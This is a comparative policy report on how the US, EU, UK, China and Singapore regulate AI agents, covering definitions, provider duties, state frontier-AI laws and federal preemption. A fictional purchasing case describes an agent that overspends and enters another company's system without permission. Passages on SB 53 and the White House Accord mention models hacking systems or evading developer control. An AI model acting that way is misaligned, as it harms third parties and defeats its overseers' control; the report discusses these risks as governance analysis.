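# How the United States and other countries govern AI agents: rules, safety testing, liability and enforcement

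## What AI agents are and who governs them

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan several steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, accounts or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent running on the same model can send an email, change a database record or place an order. Companies already use agents to write code, deal with customers and handle routine office work.

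Governments have responded with statutes, executive orders, voluntary pledges, technical standards, official guidance and court cases. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore use very different mixes of these, and the differences start to matter when an agent in one country acts in another.

### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and people dispute whether the law needs one, but existing descriptions overlap heavily. The most detailed official description is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It starts with three parts that a simple chatbot may also have: a model, usually a large language model trained on large amounts of text to produce more text; instructions in ordinary language that set out the agent's role and limits;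 and, in some cases, a memory that stores information from earlier sessions.

Planning, tools and protocols distinguish an agent from a model alone. The model plans by writing out a series of steps for the task. It calls tools, such as a program that searches a database or makes a payment. Protocols, which are shared message formats, let it exchange information with those tools and with other agents. A purchasing agent might read a stock figure, work out that a part will run out next week, ask three suppliers for prices and place an order, using each result in the next step. Because each step depends on earlier results, small errors can grow. IMDA gives the example of a model making up a stock figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or far too little.

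The agent also has controls and logs to keep it in check. The controls include access rights, automatic filters (which engineers call guardrails) and points at which a person must approve an action. The logs record the agent's actions so that someone can reconstruct them later.

IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can choose its own way to the goal. A coding agent that can search and read any file as it sees fit, but can't change any of them, has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and rewrite files, but needs a person to approve each step, has little autonomy and a large action-space. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser have the largest action-space, since they can do almost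 anything a person at that computer could do.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, with no suggestion of free will. IMDA describes four settings: a person approves every action; approves the significant ones; approves only critical ones, such as payments above a set sum; or just observes and perhaps audits the record later. Agents differ most from chatbots in the last setting. According to 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of a Brookings Institution article on agents, a chatbot hands the decision to a person, while an agent triggers the next action in another system before any person steps in.

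The best-known evidence on how much agents can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model should succeed half the time. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. It found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot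 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's original tasks, horizons had doubled every four months. The horizons measure how difficult tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. Agents do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with company data on real research work. At 80% reliability, Naam's extrapolation from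 the benchmark gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from inside OpenAI. Both results could be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most office work isn't. For an agent that buys parts, the company data are probably the better guide.

### The chain of responsibility

Several companies usually stand between a model and the people an agent affects. The model developer trains the model. The agent provider adds the instructions, tools and controls that turn it into an agent, and offers the agent to others. The deployer uses the agent in its own business. The user, often the deployer's employee, gives it tasks. The affected third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as a supplier who receives its order and may never have heard of the other companies. One company can hold several of these roles, and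 IMDA lists other participants, including the platforms agents run on and the suppliers of individual tools.

Laws and writers use the same terms for different companies. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so the term covers both the model developer and the agent provider. A "deployer" is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for purely private use. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes both EU definitions correctly but then describes deployers as the people who design, train and sell AI. A company's duties depend on its role, so a company that misunderstands the terms may prepare for the wrong duties.

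*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, under the Act, a company further down the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system. High-risk systems are those whose intended use, such as hiring or credit, triggers strict duties.

No company in the chain sees all of it. The agent provider did not train the model and, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, depends on the developer for assurances about how the model behaves. The deployer sees even less. IMDA still holds deploying organisations accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to settle obligations by contract, ask vendors for logs of tool use, and narrow the agent's task if the vendor cannot supply such features. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a small manufacturer may have little power to make a software vendor agree to such terms. *Law at the Speed of AI*,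 by contrast, argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of the deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

IMDA's diagram of the chain stops at the end user, leaving out third parties. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider's first compliance task is to draw up a complete list of what the agent does in the outside world, where its data goes, which systems it touches and whom it affects. For an agent that trades with strangers, this seems a better starting point than the chain, because most of the people it may harm are not party to the contracts.

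### Which instruments bind, and whom

A statute binds everyone who falls within its terms. The EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, requires each member state to write its content into national law. American companies face both federal and state statutes, and valid federal law can displace state law (preemption). An agent will often fall under several statutes. Besides the AI Act, Nannini and colleagues list EU laws on personal data, the security of digital products and networks, online services, data sharing and defective products, and industry-specific rules.

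An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. It binds federal agencies and affects private companies mostly indirectly, through what those agencies buy or the powers Congress has already given them. A later president can revoke it.

Voluntary commitments depend on companies keeping their word. AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that breaks its promise may still face legal consequences, because a consumer-protection agency can treat a false public statement about safety as deception.

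A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how an agent should prove its identity to another company's software. The US government favours standards that industry writes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) promotes these, along with open protocols, through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Companies may ignore a standard until a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract gives it force. The EU does this formally for "harmonised" standards. Once the Commission has officially published the reference of such a standard, the law presumes that a provider following it meets the duties it covers.

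Guidance is a regulator's advice on good practice, and IMDA's framework is an example. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* describes it as nonbinding and voluntary. The firm also notes that certain AI laws protect companies from liability if they follow recognised governance practices. Following voluntary guidance can therefore give a company a defence in court.

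A court ruling binds the parties to the case. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, lower courts must also follow the legal reasoning of higher courts, so one dispute can set the rule for an industry. Courts are slow and usually act after the damage is done. *Law at the Speed of AI* identifies *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws made for human conduct can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents after they happen.

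### The main authorities

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, is the US government's AI testing and standards body and runs the agent standards programme.
- The Federal Trade Commission is the US consumer-protection and competition agency, and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not AI is involved.
- State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws, including consumer-protection statutes, and can take companies to court.
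- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, while national authorities handle most other AI systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is that country's lead regulator of AI services.
- IMDA regulates telecommunications and media in Singapore, and wrote the country's framework for agents.

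### A purchase that goes wrong in five countries

In a fictional case, a company in the United States develops a model. A software company in Dublin builds a purchasing agent on it and sells the agent to businesses. A manufacturer in Munich uses the agent to buy parts. The manufacturer needs €40,000 of parts, but the agent orders €400,000 of them from a supplier in Singapore. The agent also enters a Shenzhen seller's computer system without permission.

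The American company is the model developer, the Dublin company the agent provider and the Munich manufacturer the deployer. The supplier and the seller are third parties. In IMDA's classification of harms, the order is an erroneous action and the entry an unauthorised one, and the two could lead to quite different legal results. The case raises at least these questions:

- Does the law of any of the five countries treat the agent as something distinct, or only as one more piece of software?
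- What did the American and Irish companies have to do before they sold their products, and which of those duties were only promises?
- Did anyone in Munich have to approve an order of that size, and would a quick click on "approve" have been enough?
- Who should have tested the model, who should have tested the finished agent, and would either test have caught the extra zero or the break-in?
- Must the manufacturer pay the Singapore supplier the additional €360,000, and can it recover the money from Dublin or from the United States?
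- Who compensates the seller in Shenzhen?
- Which authority, if any, can fine or prosecute one of these companies?
- Who has to report the break-in, to whom and how soon?
- Whose rules apply when the model, the agent, the deployer and the two injured businesses are all in different countries?

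## Whether the law treats agents as a separate category

No country in the purchasing case appears to have a statute that treats AI agents as a separate category. China and Singapore have official documents written specifically for agents, but neither is legislation. The EU's AI Act covers agents without naming them. US federal law has no modern definition of an AI agent, although an act from 2000 comes close to one. The United Kingdom, which is not part of the case, has a discussion paper on agents.

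### Four definitions compared

On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two Chinese ministries issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Xinhua's official English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), lists the same five abilities. The Opinions are government policy. AI legislation was still only an item on the State Council's 2026 work plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

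Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on May 20, 2026 and updated it on June 5. The framework describes common features of agents rather than strictly defining them. Under this description, agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets.

The UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and agentic AI as systems made up of such agents. It also ranks agents by autonomy, with five levels according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK, US, and EU All Moved on Agentic AI Governance*. The regulators thought most agents in use in March 2026 needed close supervision and could handle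 only a few steps, such as filing an expense claim. That description fits office software better than the coding agents METR was already measuring.

The AI Act defines AI systems but does not define agents separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce an output that can affect the physical world or a digital setting. The Act's examples of outputs are content, predictions, decisions and recommendations.

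| | China | Singapore | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Required | Some degree | "Increasingly autonomous" | Varying levels |
| Memory | Required | Optional | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Goal | Not mentioned | The user sets it | Mentioned only for systems of agents | Explicit or implicit |
| Several steps | Not mentioned | Usual | In the explanation, not the definition | Not mentioned |
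| Effect on the world | Execution | Action | Direct effect | Output that can have an influence |
| Status | Government policy | Voluntary guidance | Discussion paper | Binding statute |

The purchasing agent meets all four definitions. An ordinary chatbot meets the EU definition, which lists content as an output, but the UK regulators exclude software that only looks up information and answers questions. A literal reading of the Chinese definition would exclude an agent that wipes its memory after each order, though the CAC seems very unlikely to accept that argument.

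It is harder to tell whether older software counts as an agent. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives automatic stock ordering as an example of what computing has long called an agent. The UK definition might include a program that reorders bolts whenever fewer than 500 remain, because the regulators count any algorithmic system that takes in data, makes decisions and acts on them. IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative AI. The EU definition probably excludes the bolt program, since it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing.

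Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven regulatory instruments and frameworks and found technical mistakes throughout. They particularly object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a system becomes an agent when its software runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing instead of a single pass. They are right that the loop changes the system's structure, but how many times it runs before a person steps in is still a matter of degree, and regulators have good reason to care about it.

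### How the EU classifies an agent

The EU's AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues describe the omission as deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition that they would not have to rewrite whenever software design changed. In spring 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Act covers agents mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). That prompted doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system, as MLex reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary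 views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

Classification under the Act starts with the model. An agent normally contains a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, and the Act places duties on that model's developer. Those duties increase if the model is classed as posing systemic risk, either because its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or because the Commission designates it. The Commission may base a designation on the model's autonomy and use of tools. The Act therefore takes account of agent-like abilities at the level of the model, whose developer may never see the finished agent.

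A model combined with an interface is an AI system. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the law therefore has two things to regulate, the model and the agent. In the purchasing case, the American company is responsible for the model and the Dublin company for the agent.

The agent's own risk class then depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. An agent can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check. The second, which matters more for office agents, is Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and justice.

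For this last step, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, make the intended purpose the only test of whether a use is on the list, regardless of how autonomous the system is. A provider therefore cannot take its agent off the list by adding an "approve" button. Human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption, which covers work such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption.

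Buying parts is not on the list, so the Munich manufacturer's agent is an ordinary AI system, however much money it can spend. Oddly, this puts an agent that can overspend by €360,000 with nobody watching in a lower class than a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who reads every application. The European Commission says in a footnote that software for comparing tenders is not high-risk just because a bidder might be self-employed, unless it in effect selects or excludes the person rather than the offer. A purchasing agent that scored one-person workshops on their owners' careers might therefore be high-risk.

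### A general agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the Dublin company also sells an office agent for any purpose, and a customer gives it a folder of job applications and tells it to rank the candidates. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, gives a very similar example, in which a document summariser becomes a different use case once someone uses it on hiring records.

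Ranking applicants is clearly high-risk. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission considers it enough that the software appreciably influences the decision, even if a recruiter can overrule it. An agent that only converted the applications to another file format could qualify for the exemption. Splitting the work among three agents, so that one reads, one scores and one arranges interviews, would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission treats linked agents as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

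Who counts as the provider depends on how the Dublin company sold the agent. If its brochures, contracts and manuals present the agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission will treat hiring as part of the agent's intended purpose, especially where that use is feasible and foreseeable. The agent was then high-risk from the start, so the Dublin company is its provider and the customer is only a deployer. The company would still be the provider if its terms of service forbade use in recruitment but its advertising showed a recruiter using the agent.

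The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that widely marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a demanding standard. Many providers do advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

If the Dublin company clearly excluded hiring in all its material, the responsibility moves to the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. It isn't clear whether a small firm can change the purpose just by typing one sentence. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will have to address this.

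Osmond and Jego consider the concept of intended purpose unsuitable for agents, because an agent chooses its own steps and the developer cannot foresee them. The recruitment case doesn't really support them, since anyone can predict that some customers will ask the agent to rank applicants, even without knowing each step it will take. Their objection is much stronger where nobody asked for people to be ranked. For example, an agent told to reduce spending on freelancers might start scoring them, and then neither the provider nor the customer would have intended a use that is on the list.

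The draft guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules for listed uses apply from December 2, 2027.

### What US federal law defines

No federal statute appears to define AI agents in the modern sense. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major statute, regulation or treaty. NIST's main guide to AI risk has only a general definition of an AI system, much like the EU's. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework does not define agents either, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. However, section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Defense Department to set up a committee on advanced AI, which must study agentic AI among other subjects.

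The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 is more useful than any of these. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time. The purchasing agent easily fits this definition. But Congress wrote the definition so that contracts made by software could be valid, and it imposes no safety duties.

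The United States has guidance on AI agents but no statute specifically governing them. On May 1, 2026, US agencies co-signed guidance on the careful adoption of agents with partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Writers sometimes state that the country has no guidance on agentic AI, but that claim is out of date and rests on one remark quoted in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a short Congressional Research Service brief on defence and cyberattacks. The brief, last updated on February 3, 2026, quotes a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, which reported "no known official government guidance or policies yet specifically on agentic AI".

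### The argument for a law specifically for agents

Chinese officials and several researchers supply the parts of a case for agent-specific law:

1. Agents combine freedom to choose their own steps with permission to act on important systems. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official blames this combination for leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control.
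2. The danger depends more on an agent's permissions and surrounding software than on its model. Osmond and Jego note that a leading model used only to write text has no agency, while an older, smaller one running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal.
3. Agents can cause harm together when none of them is faulty. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites a market crash in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes although no single system had malfunctioned.
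4. General AI law mostly looks elsewhere, at the power of the model and the purpose its provider declares. It therefore burdens some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones.
5. A law with a category for agents could attach duties directly to permissions, loops and interactions.

The usual answer is that general law already covers agents. Product law deals with defective software, fraud law with deception and computer-access law with break-ins, and all three apply whether or not the software is an agent. The four regulators in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) agree that agents fall within existing UK regimes. They note that a single retail assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and competition all at once. Organisations in Singapore also remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus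 Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Definitions are also easy to get wrong. If Osmond and Jego are right about the mistakes in existing ones, a legislature would quite likely enact another flawed definition, and a statute is slower to correct than guidance. Their own proposed definition has a serious flaw, because it describes agents as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, that excludes an agent that has no guardrails or breaks through them.

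General law seems to cover most of the harms, but it can be hard to apply. Fraud and computer-access offences often depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody in Munich intended to enter the Shenzhen seller's system. The law is even harder to apply when harm occurs and no agent was faulty. The Commission's rule on linked agents wouldn't help there, because it applies only where the agents serve a high-risk purpose together, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that meet once in a market have no common purpose.

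These gaps are a good argument for specific duties but a weaker one for a separate legal category, because a legislature could require records from any software that can make large payments without defining an agent. The EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group took a similar position in November 2026 in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They asked the EU to enforce its existing laws and to require stronger testing and oversight where a system is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse.

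Even in China, which defines agents separately, the definition has little effect on which rules apply. The Opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs, vary the controls by setting and potential impact. Agents in sensitive sectors face measures such as registration with the authorities, testing and recalls, while those for office work or entertainment are subject mainly to self-assessment and industry rules. The EU's list of uses follows a similar principle. Unlike the AI Act, the Opinions also divide decisions between the user and the agent.

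### Shared words and different aims

Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compared thirteen instruments that bear on agents, focusing on China's Opinions. The instruments include statutes, executive orders, Singapore's framework, the Five Eyes guidance and the African Union's AI strategy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), they share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, which hides quite different ideas of what governance is for. In Backer's view, the EU aims to protect fundamental rights, Singapore to protect market integrity, the Five Eyes to strengthen cybersecurity, Canada to hold officials accountable, and the African Union to promote development. He sees China as pursuing socialist modernisation under the party-state, and the United States as combining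 market sovereignty with national security.

The definitions partly support this. In the AI Act, "autonomy" is part of a description broad enough to cover almost any AI system. IMDA treats it as something a company chooses when it designs an agent, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) treats it as a source of danger. The description of China is the most convincing. The Opinions that define agents also identify 19 settings in which to promote them, and the CAC presents the document as part of a programme that aims for adoption of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027. "Market integrity" seems a poor description of Singapore's framework, which is mostly about how a company can keep its own agents under control.

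Backer also suggests that these documents appeared at nearly the same time because of a shared recognition that existing rules do not deal adequately with agents. The documents selected are weak evidence for that, since the AI Act dates from June 2024 and does not mention agents, and the OECD's recommendation is about AI in general. Backer is more cautious about the disagreements between the documents, and says the operative texts may differ less than the rhetoric around them.

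## What developers and providers must do, by law or by promise

In the United States, the federal government mostly asks model developers for promises, while binding duties come from the states, mainly California and soon New York. The EU has the longest list of legal duties but has postponed a large part of it. China has a policy on agents and, separately, binding rules for AI services offered to the public. Singapore offers advice, and the UK applies existing laws. The California and New York laws apply only to developers of the most capable models. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model, like the Dublin company in the purchasing case, therefore has no duties under them, even though it decides which tools the agent gets. In the EU, such a company has heavy duties only if its agent is high-risk.

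### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell agents, are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of oversight:

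1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
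4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

In the promise that bears most directly on agents, companies commit to preventing their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The purchasing agent's entry into the Shenzhen seller's system is the kind of event this describes. But only the model developer makes the promise, and only if it is one of the six companies. None of the four layers covers an agent that orders ten times too many parts.

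The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

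The external auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The audit's value therefore depends heavily on the standards behind the controls, and the companies agreed only to meet regularly to work these out.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.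 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to be hired a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, which may be practical because an audit takes time to prepare, but leaves them little to audit at first.

Both the accord and the dates are voluntary. When the task force started work in October, it warned AI labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no way to punish such a failure.

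### State law in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

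A large frontier developer must:

- write and publish a safety framework, and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does in that case, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
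- publish, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and of the part that outside evaluators played.
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model that includes its intended uses and restrictions. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and must not retaliate against whistleblowers or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

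The definition of catastrophic risk is unusually relevant to agents because it lists causes that involve actions an agent might take but a chatbot mostly can't. These include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, doing something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers only harm on a large scale, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

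In the purchasing case, the American developer would have had to consider break-ins by its model when it assessed catastrophic risk. The €360,000 loss is far too small to count as catastrophic. The Dublin company has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model itself.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amended act is close to California's and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Large frontier developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so neither state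 directly forbids a developer to release a dangerous model, and both rely instead on disclosure and on holding companies to what they have disclosed.

### The December 2025 order and preemption

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot displace state law by itself, as a federal statute or an agency's rule under one can, so this one uses the government's other powers:

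- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden trade between states.
- The Commerce Department had to identify state laws it considers onerous, and states with such laws risk losing some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
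- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when a state law that makes companies alter truthful AI outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
- White House advisers had to draft a federal statute that would displace state AI laws, though not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchases of AI.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If a court accepted this, a company could break federal law by obeying state law. The theory fits Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order criticises by name, much better than it fits SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not alter a model's answers.

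The advisers' draft became the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. It would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Congress has not enacted the framework, and members of both parties have drafted alternatives. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years. A safety group objected that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

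No federal statute appears to have preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. Developers still have to decide how much to spend on complying with laws that Congress might soon override.

### Bills blocked in the Senate

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that went well beyond the state laws. It would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

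Two senators tried a shortcut. A bill can pass the Senate by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch", which the company, not the government, would be responsible for using. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology first and that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another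 study could cause more delay. Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable, but thresholds like California's would deal with most of it.

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for unanimous consent to his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on September 29, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). These two defeats are weak evidence of how a majority would have voted, because one senator was enough to cause each of them.

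### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties depend on the classes described earlier. The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

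A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks it creates across the EU. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that the model will reach it.

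These duties can pass to a company that modifies a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few agent providers will come near that. The Dublin company could therefore adjust the American model for its own purposes without counting as a model provider. It is still entitled to the developer's documentation, which at least partly addresses the problem of companies depending on models they did not train.

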